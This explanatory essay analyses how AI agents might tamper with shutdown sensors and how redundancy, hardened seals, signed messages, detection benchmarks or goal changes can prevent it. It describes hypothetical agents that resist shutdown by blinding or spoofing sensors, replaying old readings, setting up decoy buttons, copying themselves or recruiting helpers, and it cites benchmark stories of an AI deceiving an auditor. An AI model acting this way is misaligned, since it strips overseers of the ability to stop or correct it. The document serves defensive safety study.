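# Protecting AI shutdown sensors: making tampering costly or removing the reason to tamper

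## When an agent gains by tampering with a shutdown sensor

A shutdown signal is a message, such as a button press, instructing an AI agent or its hardware to stop. The shutdown sensor is the device or channel that detects and reports this message, such as a switch, a camera pointed at an operator's console, or a program that reads incoming network traffic. An agent tampers with the sensor when it causes a report other than the one the builders designed the sensor to give. The agent might cut a wire, cover a lens, or replay an old reading from when nobody had pressed the button. Stop switches on ordinary machines fail through wear or bad wiring. AI systems differ, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, because they can model their own stop mechanisms and act to defeat them.

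Engineers can protect a sensor in two broad ways. The first is to make tampering difficult, likely to fail or likely to be noticed, while leaving the agent's goals unchanged. This relies on using several sensors so that fooling one is not enough (redundancy), and on making a sensor physically or cryptographically difficult to alter (hardening). The second is to change the agent's goals so that it would gain nothing even from successful tampering.

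Supporters of deterrence argue that an agent will leave a sensor alone if fooling it is hard and risky enough, whatever the agent's goals are. Critics answer that an agent with a motive to avoid shutdown will keep looking for a way around these obstacles, and that a capable enough agent will find one.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues made an early version of the critics' case in *Corrigibility* (2015), while looking for agents that cooperate with correction. They compared penalizing manipulation to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that is going to burn the bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. They argued that an agent that still stands to gain by deceiving its programmers will search for methods that the penalty's definition misses, and that a program running such a search is dangerous even if its builders expect the search to fail. They thought it unwise to build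 "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot." They offered this as a judgment about good design. It is a reason to prefer removing the incentive to tamper where that is possible, but it does not settle how much a barrier is worth where it is not.

### Why most goals favor staying on

The standard model of such an agent is the expected-utility maximizer. Its utility function gives each outcome a number. For every available action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest sum. Such an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if its utility function places no value on survival itself. If the numbers count scientific facts discovered, for example, a future in which the agent keeps running will usually score higher, because it can't discover anything after it stops. Avoiding shutdown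 becomes an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues only because it helps achieve its other goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Words like "want" and "believe" are shorthand in this literature, since, as Thornley notes, the agent need only act as if it had wants and beliefs.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the intuition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, then compare how many goals favor shutdown with how many favor avoiding it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example in which an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Swapping the value of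 shutdown with that of a right-room state worth 1 makes that state worth 3, so the agent goes right. Across all such rearrangements of the values, at least as many favor going right as favor shutting down, because the right room has more states where the agent can end up.

Thorstad doubts that this counting argument reveals much about real agents. Designers do not draw goals at random from the set of reshufflings, and an agent acts on its own goal, regardless of what other goals in the set would favor. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. The same argument then predicts that most agents will enter the network. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy fix, and if it is wrong, the counting argument is a poor guide. These are good objections to a forecast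 that trained agents will mostly resist shutdown. They do not affect the conditional claim that an agent has a reason to avoid stopping if it would lose by it, which is the only claim the analysis of sensors needs.

Some goals give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown rather than prevent it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, describe an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Given access to its off-button, it would push the button.

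### Ignoring a signal and never receiving it

If an operator presses the shutdown button and the machine keeps running, either the agent received the signal and ignored it, or the sensor never reported the press. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a causal model that helps distinguish these cases. The model runs from an early decision by the agent to the human's request, then to the agent's later decision whether to obey, and then to shutdown. The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person never asks to stop, or it could receive the request and open a new chat window anyway.

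A sensor sits between a person's shutdown request and the agent's decision to obey. If the agent has blinded the sensor, it doesn't receive the request, so even an agent fully disposed to obey won't act on it. The model also allows for a request that stops the machine directly, as when someone pulls a robot's plug. In that case the agent's willingness to comply doesn't matter, and it can resist only by interfering before the signal takes effect.

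An agent that shuts down whenever it observes a button press can still gain by preventing the press. In the model that Soares and colleagues built, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes whether they pressed it and acts again. Its utility function rewards ordinary work if it observes no press and shutting down if it observes one. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can also start with an action that reduces the value of its work to 90 but cuts the chance of a press to 0.2. That action has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 = 72, compared with 0.5 × 100 = 50 for not interfering, so the agent takes it.

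Soares and colleagues proved in general that, for any such action, the agent prefers to interfere if the value of shutdown is below some threshold. With these invented numbers, the threshold is about 73. If shutdown is worth too much, the agent gains by causing the press instead. Utility indifference is a correction meant to avoid both problems by making shutdown worth as much to the agent as continuing.

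*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally models the gap between what a sensor reports and what is true. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by sending it rewards. The model separates the true reward, which the designers intended, from the observed reward, which the agent receives after a "corruption function" has altered it in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading, although the true reward there is small. If the corruption can take any form, no agent can be sure of doing much better than the worst possible agent, because every world has a counterpart with identical readings and the true rewards reversed. Cross-checking can solve this problem when the corruption is limited. If at most q states give corrupt readings, an agent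 can learn the true reward of every state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, since a majority of those readings must be right. This result has limited relevance to redundant shutdown sensors because it assumes that the corruption is fixed. The paper leaves open the case in which the agent's own actions change the corruption, as they do in tampering.

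### The decision rule

A simple model, made for exposition, puts the agent's choice on one line. Let p be the chance that tampering succeeds, as the agent estimates it. G is the gain from tampering: how much better the agent expects to do, by its own goals, if tampering succeeds. L is its loss if humans catch it, and C is what it spends on the attempt in time, energy or computing power, whether or not the attempt works. Leaving the sensor alone counts as zero. The agent tampers when

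pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0.

Suppose G = 100, L = 50 and C = 10. At p = 0.2 the expression comes to 20 − 40 − 10 = −30, and the agent leaves the sensor alone. At p = 0.6 it comes to 60 − 20 − 10 = +30, and the agent tampers. Collecting the terms in p gives the point at which it switches, p = (L + C)/(G + L), which here is 60/150 = 0.4. Changing one number at a time moves that point:

| Change to the example | G | L | C | The agent tampers once p exceeds |
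|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Heavier loss if caught | 100 | 200 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Costlier attempt | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Larger gain | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.06 |
| No gain | 0 | 50 | 10 | 1.20, which no probability can |

Adding sensors lowers p, because the agent has to fool more of them. It also raises L, the loss the agent should expect, because disagreement among the sensors can expose an attempt that would otherwise go unpenalized. Hardening the sensors lowers p and raises C. Neither method changes G. Removing the incentive changes only G, and once G is zero, the expression cannot be positive, whatever the value of p.

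The model is a simplification that allows the agent only one attempt and assumes that every failed attempt is caught. The probability p is the agent's own estimate, so a sensor the agent doesn't know about cannot deter tampering, though it may catch it, and an overconfident agent will tamper even when the odds are bad. The loss L is hard to raise if humans are about to stop the agent anyway, because threatening to stop it for tampering adds nothing. The loss then has to come from something else, such as a change to the agent's goals or the end of other copies it values.

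*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a similar model, in which an agent decides whether to confront its human overseers. In this model, p is the chance that the humans attempt a shutdown, and C is the one-time cost of a confrontation. An aligned agent is represented as one whose C is far above any possible gain, or equivalently as one whose values rule out confrontation. Although the two are equivalent in the model, it is useful to distinguish them when protecting sensors, because a lock on a sensor and an agent's values can fail for quite different reasons.

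### Thornley's theorems

Thornley sets three requirements for an agent that is both safe to switch off and useful. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. The problem would be easy without the third requirement. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero poses no shutdown problem because it does not know that people could turn it off and has no means of stopping them.

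Three theorems show why the requirements conflict. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these choices change only the probability of a press. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent with one another and do not depend on which options are available, and that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. It also assumes that the agent prefers better chances of better outcomes, is indifferent to moving probability between equally good outcomes, and does not mind manipulation in itself. The proof does not need a full utility function. Thornley writes about a button, but the reasoning also applies to a sensor, because a sensor that fails to report a press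 leaves the agent running just as an unpressed button does.

The Second Theorem shows that it is hard for an agent to have no preference about the button if, for every pair of outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines a fact-finding agent that may have a short life or a long one and may discover between zero and five facts in either. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, then adding a fact to either life makes the agent prefer that life. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

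Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how widely the First Theorem applies, not its proof, arguing that the theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that continuing may end badly, and an agent that cares about human preferences will also be averse to defying the request. In the decision rule, the request reduces G, perhaps below zero. The argument also applies to some extent to tampering in advance, because an agent that would heed a warning has a reason to preserve the sensor that delivers it. But it depends on the agent's respect for human wishes or judgment, and a shutdown sensor is there largely for cases where the designers failed to instill either form of respect.

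The First Theorem assumes that manipulation takes no time or resources. In practice it takes both, but Thornley's Third Theorem shows that this won't always keep an agent away from the button. An agent with any patience, meaning any willingness to accept less now for more later, will in some cases give up part of its goals at an earlier time to prevent or cause a press at a later one. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it will forgo the 50 to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. In the decision rule, this means G = 101, C = 50 and L = 0, and an agent that maximizes the expected number of facts would take the gamble at any chance of success above 0.495.

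Thornley considers training the agent to dislike manipulation, which would break one of the First Theorem's assumptions. Trainers could put the agent where it can block a person's access to the button and give it less reward whenever it does. The agent might then learn to avoid only that method and still use others, such as building a decoy button, talking people out of pressing the real one or making copies of itself that do not respond to the button. The dislike might also be too weak, because it works like an addition to C and an opportunity larger than any in training could outweigh it. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of a solution.

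Designers could also make the agent less patient. An impatient agent will give up less to manipulate the button, but it will also be less useful, because most worthwhile work requires some waiting. Thornley considers the key question about this approach to be whether humans can ensure that manipulating the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. Anyone who relies on redundancy or hardening has to answer the same question for patient agents too.

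## How redundant sensors and hardened hardware raise the cost

Suppose three devices monitor a shutdown button: an electrical contact under it, a camera pointed at the operator's hand, and a strain gauge in the mounting that registers force. An agent trying to keep running after the button is pressed has to find all three, reach each one, and alter its signal before any of them reports the press.

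With three sensors, the number the agent must fool depends on the rule that combines their reports. If the machine stops whenever any one sensor reports a press, the agent must fool all three. If it stops on a majority, the agent must fool two. If it stops only when all three agree, the agent needs to fool just one, so the extra sensors make its task easier. If the agent has a 0.1 chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding shutdown after a press is 0.001 under the any-one rule, 0.028 under the majority rule and 0.271 under the unanimous rule.

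The any-one rule causes more false alarms than the majority rule. If each sensor wrongly reports a press on one day in a hundred, the machine halts by mistake on about three days in a hundred under the any-one rule and about three in ten thousand under the majority rule. If operators tire of false alarms and switch to a majority vote, the agent's chance of success becomes 28 times larger. The calculations below assume the any-one rule.

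### Why different sensors matter more than extra ones

The figure of 0.001 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is correct only if fooling one sensor makes fooling the others no more likely. Suppose instead that a tenth of successful attacks fool all three sensors together, perhaps because the sensors take software updates from the same server. The chance of fooling all three with one attack is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance of fooling each sensor separately is 0.09, so the chance of fooling all three separately is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.011, roughly eleven times the figure for independent sensors.

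The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of sensors and other proportions of shared attacks.

| Number of sensors | No attacks shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |

If 10% of attacks are shared across sensors, going from three sensors to five barely changes the probability that tampering succeeds, and no number of sensors can bring it below 0.01. Keeping three sensors and reducing the shared proportion to 1% lowers the probability to 0.002.

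A difference of this size can determine whether the agent tampers. If the agent stands to gain 10,000, and the loss of 50 and attempt cost of 10 from the earlier decision rule still apply, it will tamper once its chance of success exceeds 60/10,050, or about 0.006. Three independent sensors keep the chance below that level, but three sensors with a tenth of attacks in common do not.

Three copies of the same camera share nearly every weakness, so an agent with a 0.1 probability of fooling one has almost the same probability of fooling all three. A camera and a strain gauge share fewer weaknesses, since covering the camera's lens does not affect the gauge's measurement of force. But even different kinds of sensors may depend on the same power supply, clock or maintenance contractor. The percentages in the table also assume that an attacker finds its methods at random, whereas an agent that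 has studied the installation will try the shared weakness first.

The weaknesses that sensors share are often in the system that collects their readings. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, discusses building many redundant sensors and deliberately attacking them to learn how they fail. But it warns of an extreme case in which a "sensor reading" is simply whatever ends up in a dataset in a datacenter, so an AI that seizes control could erase the evidence from every sensor at once. A shutdown system has the same weakness if all its sensors report to one program that decides whether to cut the power. Builders can avoid this by giving each sensor its own switch on the power line, so that any one of them can stop the machine.

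### Seals, key-erasing enclosures and signed messages

Redundancy leaves each sensor as easy to fool as before, so builders also harden the sensors and the channels that carry their reports.

A tamper-evident seal, such as a numbered loop or an adhesive label, shows whether someone has opened the box that holds a sensor. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that spent years attacking such seals. In *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006) explains that a seal, unlike a lock, records entry but does not resist it. In the decision rule, a seal therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of an attempt. It makes the agent's loss more likely, but only if someone inspects it. With monthly inspections, an agent could use an opened sensor for up to a month. A seal also does not protect against interference that leaves the box shut, such as a photograph placed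 in front of the lens.

A tamper-responding enclosure detects intrusion without an inspector, for example through a mesh of fine wires that breaks when someone drills into it, and then erases a secret key stored inside. The device needs that key to prove its identity, so nobody will accept its reports after an intrusion.

Johnston's team developed "anti-evidence" seals on a similar principle. Each seal stores information at installation showing that nobody has tampered yet, and erases it as soon as it detects an intrusion, which leaves the intruder nothing to hide or counterfeit. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the next inspection, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase that evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes, some of them mechanical.

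Erasing the key deters an agent only if the missing key has consequences. An agent that would benefit from a silent shutdown sensor could damage the enclosure to make it erase the key. Builders can prevent this by having the machine run only while it keeps receiving proof that the sensor is intact and the button is unpressed. The agent then has to forge reports, which is much harder than suppressing them. But any power cut or broken cable will also stop the machine, and an agent that wanted to be shut down, like the one Goldstein and Robinson describe, could easily trigger a shutdown. The enclosure also erases the key only if its own detectors notice the intrusion.

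Digital signatures protect the sensor's messages in transit. The sensor uses its secret key to compute a number, called a signature, from each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature for a different message is impractical without the secret key, so an agent that controls the network between the button and the machine can't change "pressed" to "not pressed" without the receiver noticing. It could still record a genuine "not pressed" message and play it back later. To prevent this, the sensor can include the time in each message, or the receiver can send a fresh random number for the sensor to sign.

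A valid signature shows which device sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. If an agent puts a screen in front of the camera and plays footage of an untouched button, the camera will sign an accurate report of what the screen shows. A stronger key wouldn't help, because the deception happens before the camera signs anything.

Many server processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area meant to keep code and data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that such an environment can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. An operator could use this attestation to check that the program listening for a shutdown signal is the original version, but not that the information it receives is true.

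### The diamond with a security tag

ARC's usual example of sensor tampering, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. A machine-learning system predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The problem is to distinguish cases where the system predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake.

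A commenter on ARC's post about distinguishing mechanisms proposed protecting the diamond with cryptography. The diamond would contain a small security tag that holds a secret and is powered by incoming light. A laser would send the tag a rapid series of challenges, and a high-speed camera would record its answers. The exchange would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag holds the secret without revealing anything else about it. Recording old answers would not help an attacker, because each challenge would be new.

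To fake the camera's view, an AI would have to supply correct answers along with a convincing picture. It could steal the diamond and remove the tag, then extract the tag's secret, move the tag into a lookalike stone, or connect it to the system producing the false images. In each case it would have to finish between one camera frame and the next, which at a thousand frames a second allows one millisecond. The commenter accepted that all of this is physically possible but argued that designers could make it extremely hard.

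A commenter replying in the same discussion agreed that cryptography helps a great deal when an AI might intercept signals on their way into a datacenter, and thought it plausible that hardened sensors could withstand even far more capable attackers. But the commenter said the weak point was attaching the tag. The hardware can destroy the secret only if something detects an intruder, so the scheme still depends on sensors.

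The objection is sound, because the proof shows only that the tag is present and responding. The tag is connected to the diamond by a physical attachment. If an intruder moves the tag to a piece of glass without triggering the erasure, every later proof will be valid even though the diamond is gone. Curiel suggested a related design on the forum LessWrong, in which a chip in the diamond constantly sends signed, timestamped signals and the AI must keep it active. Curiel hoped that protecting the diamond would be the best way to do that, and ideally the only way. This also fails if the chip comes off intact. Both designs still help, because the defender can concentrate on guarding one small joint instead of every camera and cable.

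A shutdown button with its own secret key has a similar weakness. The key can prove that the contact inside that button is open, but not that the operator can reach the button or that the button on the operator's desk is the one containing the key. In Thornley's example, the operator presses a decoy button while the real one correctly signals that nobody has pressed it.

In one respect, the diamond is easier to protect than a shutdown sensor. ARC wants hardening to make tampering more difficult than the intended task, so that a system looking for actions that produce good camera readings would find it easier to guard the diamond than to fake the pictures. But an agent that operators have decided to stop has almost no honest way to keep running except persuading them to change their minds. A barrier around its shutdown sensor therefore has to make tampering difficult enough to outweigh the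 agent's whole gain from it.

### How seals and secure processors have fared

Johnston's team examined 244 seals in detail, including government and commercial models whose prices differed by a factor of up to 10,000, and defeated all of them. To defeat a seal means to remove it and then reseal the container, with the original or a counterfeit, so that the usual inspection doesn't detect the tampering. One practiced person did this alone with low-tech tools. The table gives figures for the fastest attack on each seal.

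| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. But each additional dollar in a seal's price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, which describes the same 244 seals, notes that more than half were in use for critical applications and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. In an earlier Los Alamos study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers spoofed all 79 seals they examined.

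These figures are better evidence that attacks are cheap than that they reliably deceive an alert inspector. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals and confirmed only 7% of them in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. It tested another 7% less formally. It demonstrated 22% to users or inspectors, who agreed that the attacks would work, and convinced them of another 30% with only a briefing. The team had no users to test the remaining 34% against, so it relied on its own judgment.

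Johnston also reported that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, which more often changed how people install and inspect the seal than the seal itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006), a presentation by the same team, describes defeating seals as mostly a matter of fooling people, unlike defeating locks or safes. Someone protecting a shutdown sensor is therefore likely to gain more from training inspectors to recognize attacked seals than from buying expensive seals. In a Los Alamos release, the researchers caution that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security program has failed.

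Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, writes that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how difficult their seals are to defeat. This matters for the decision rule because builders have to guess the agent's chance of tampering successfully. If they think it is 0.05 and the agent correctly estimates 0.6, they will expect the agent to be deterred when it is not.

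Trusted execution environments are far more sophisticated than seals, but attackers with physical access have defeated them cheaply too. SecurityWeek reports that researchers broke AMD's protections in late 2024 with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment. In 2025, the same researchers got past both Intel's and AMD's protections with Battering RAM, which used a $50 device. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, puts the price at less than 50 euros and says the team extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers.

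In October 2025 another group, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, announced TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the group used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's more recent protections. According to a report that Schneier quotes, the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the kernel, the core of the operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the two earlier attacks on Intel processors worked only on a generation that uses an older type of memory, while the new one extends to three later generations. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because the product is not designed to resist physical attacks.

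Stealing a signing key is especially damaging to a shutdown system. Whoever holds the key can sign readings that no sensor took, and the receiver cannot distinguish them from real ones.

However, an agent that exists only as software cannot attach a device to a server. It would need a robot, or a person it could deceive or pay. Finding that person and getting them into a guarded server room would cost far more than the equipment. TEE.fail also requires compromising the kernel, but that is a software attack the agent might manage without help. Secure processors therefore still have some value as a barrier to AI agents despite the attacks of 2024 and 2025, but much of that value comes from the locks and staff that control access to the building.

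### Detection as a cost

The decision rule assumed that humans never discover a successful attempt, but they may discover it later. Let d be the chance that they discover it in time to take back the gain and impose the loss. The agent then keeps its gain with probability p(1 − d), which replaces p in the rule. In the original example, where the threshold was 0.4, an agent with a 0.6 chance of success would go ahead. If d is 0.5, its chance of keeping the gain falls to 0.3, and it leaves the sensor alone. If humans discover the tampering only after the agent has finished what it stayed on to do, they can take back much less.

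Shutdown sensors are hard to monitor because the event they detect is rare. A blinded sensor that always reports "not pressed" will agree with the working sensors until someone presses the button. Comparing sensors therefore reveals little before then, so operators need to send test signals at unpredictable times. The tests must look like real presses to the agent, or it can restore the sensor for each test and blind it again afterward.

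Comparing sensor readings fails if the agent has fooled every sensor. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the nonprofit AI safety organization Redwood Research, presents a set of test problems for this situation. It defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The researchers hoped to detect it using what a model has already learned. A model that accurately predicts the readings, including false ones, may contain information about why a reading will look good.

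One of their four datasets turns ARC's diamond into short computer programs. A "vault" begins as a list containing a diamond. Code written for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the vault, and three measurements check its contents: the greatest shine of any object inside, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements therefore come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

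The detector learns from trusted examples, whose measurements are always right, and untrusted examples, whose measurements are sometimes wrong, though no labels show which ones. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement is positive even though the diamond is gone, and in another 40%, every measurement is positive and the diamond is there. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random genuine case above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

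Ordinary training can go wrong here because, in the trusted examples, the diamond is in the vault exactly when all three measurements are positive. A detector trained on them may learn to predict the measurements instead of whether the diamond is there, and it would then approve all successful tampering.

Another dataset consists of stories that the language model GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In each story, an auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor instead of making the money. The methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most datasets but did not reach maximum performance.

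The researchers prepared the discrepancies themselves and did not train an AI to tamper, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector works against an agent trying to evade it. For work on more capable agents, the benchmarks offer a way to compare detectors on cases where the right answer is known.

### When tampering might be undetectable

Detectors of this kind assume that true and faked readings arise through different processes inside the model, and that some practical procedure can distinguish the two. In its post on distinguishing mechanisms, ARC asks whether the second assumption might be false and gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller number a at random, raising it to the power n, and dividing by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most composite numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael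 numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, but the test gives the same result for both. If someone uses it to search for a large prime with an additional property that is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may keep returning Carmichael numbers. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a prediction that the cameras will show happy people. Primes correspond to actions that really make people happy, and Carmichael numbers to actions that tamper with the cameras. An AI that searches for actions with good predicted readings could select tampering even though its predictions don't distinguish the two cases.

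The analogy is incomplete, because mathematicians have found better tests that do catch Carmichael numbers. ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient method can distinguish. Even so, the post's author guessed there was only about a 20% chance that a precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. The author doubted it partly because people knew the Fermat test long before they had a reliable replacement. An AI might similarly learn to predict sensor readings long before anyone finds a way to detect the faked ones.

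Hardening sensors could make tampering easier to detect. ARC suggests that designers might make sensors robust enough that an agent would almost never defeat them by accident, even if a deliberate attack could still succeed. Successful tampering would then require a process aimed at it, and a detector could look for that process in the part of the system that proposes actions. ARC considers this detection harder than hardening the sensors, because a system might propose successful plans without distinguishing tampering from honest work.

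An agent could also build or recruit another agent to do the tampering, which is simple to propose no matter how strong the sensor is. But the helper would still have to tamper deliberately, so a detector might catch the tampering at that stage. ARC also proposes that overseers closely monitor the original agent's actions for signs of delegation.

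## The argument that cost-based defenses fail as capability grows

Varied sensors, seals, signatures and detectors all leave the gain from tampering unchanged, so critics conclude that they only postpone failure. Their argument has four steps:

- An agent that would gain by tampering keeps looking for a way to do it.
- As the agent becomes more capable, it considers more ways, and each costs it less.
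- Designers cannot list every way in advance, so they cannot block every one.
- Any barrier that stays the same will therefore eventually fail.

Under the decision rule, an agent tampers when pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0. Growing capability raises p and lowers C. G stays positive and may grow, because a more capable agent can usually accomplish more if it keeps running. The table shows a hypothetical agent at three stages of development, facing the same barrier each time, with L fixed at 50.

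| Stage | p | C | G | pG − (1 − p)L − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 40 | 100 | −82.5 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 20 | 150 | −30 |
| Late | 0.40 | 5 | 200 | +45 |

The agent leaves the sensor alone until the late stage, when it tampers.

A rising p does not guarantee this result. Suppose p approaches 0.3 but never exceeds it, and G stays at 100. Even if attempts cost nothing, the agent tampers only if p exceeds 50/150, or about 0.33, so it never does. If G can grow, that ceiling no longer protects the sensor, because at p = 0.3 a gain of about 117 is enough. The argument therefore depends on how high p and G can go.

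### Unlisted routes and the search for them

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) reach the critics' conclusion in a closely related case. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, they study agents that interfere with the process that computes their rewards. Designers could isolate or encrypt that process, but the researchers do not expect this to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. They prefer designs in which tampering does not help the agent get reward, which under stated assumptions hold up however capable the agent becomes. They support these designs with formal arguments, but their claim about isolation and encryption is only an expectation.

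One of its examples suggests why a list of blocked routes is likely to be incomplete. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves triggers a bug that lets the player run arbitrary code. A capable agent rewarded for its score could use the bug to set the score directly. Someone protecting the score would probably not think to forbid those moves.

Suppose designers have blocked 99% of the possible routes to tampering and the agent considers routes at random. Its chance of finding at least one open route after n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. If only one route in a million is open, 1,000 tries give a 0.1% chance, but ten million make success nearly certain. A long enough search will find an open route if one exists, unless there are so many routes that no feasible search can cover enough of them.

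An agent with something to gain will not necessarily search, though, because searching also has a cost. In the original example, with G = 100, L = 50 and C = 10, the agent leaves the sensor alone if the only route it knows has a 0.2 chance of working. Suppose that looking for a better route costs 1 and has a 5% chance of finding one that works with probability 0.9. Trying that route would be worth 90 − 5 − 10 = 75, so the search is worth 0.05 × 75 = 3.75, more than it costs, and the agent searches. If the chance of finding the route were 1%, the search would be worth only 0.75 and the agent would not search. A barrier that looks hard enough to get past can therefore deter the search as well as the attempt. But an agent can often search just by thinking, which takes little effort, and humans cannot penalize a search they don't notice.

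Deterrence of this kind can also disappear quickly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. In early runs, Claude stopped and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the task is impossible. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas, and after a few more short prompts it found a better attack on a weakened version of AES. Claude was doing assigned research and had no shutdown to avoid, but it gave up because of the cipher's reputation only until someone challenged that reasoning.

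### Designing as if every barrier will fail

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, turns the worry about open-ended search into a design rule that operators and an advanced AI should never come into conflict. Under this rule, designers of an off-switch should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it.

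The entry, like Soares and colleagues, objects to running a search for harmful actions and hoping that it fails. Designers who rely on a barrier to keep an AI off the internet have to anticipate every kind of route, including strange ones such as producing cellphone signals by carefully timing its use of memory. The entry adds that even this example is too tame, because people were able to think of it.

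In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last updated in 2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the principle to an extreme case. He asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be disastrous, he argues, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. He compares it to a fault in rocket software that would cause a crash if four planets lined up. NASA would fix it even if the planets weren't due to align for a century.

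In the decision rule, an omnipotent agent has p = 1 and C = 0, so the losses drop out and the agent tampers whenever G > 0. Cost-based defenses therefore cannot deter an omnipotent agent that gains from tampering. Removing the gain prevents tampering however capable the agent is.

The test also rules out relying on programmers to watch for sudden jumps in an AI's abilities and press a pause button. That plan works only if the programmers can react faster than any jump. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect new abilities and pause until someone approves their use.

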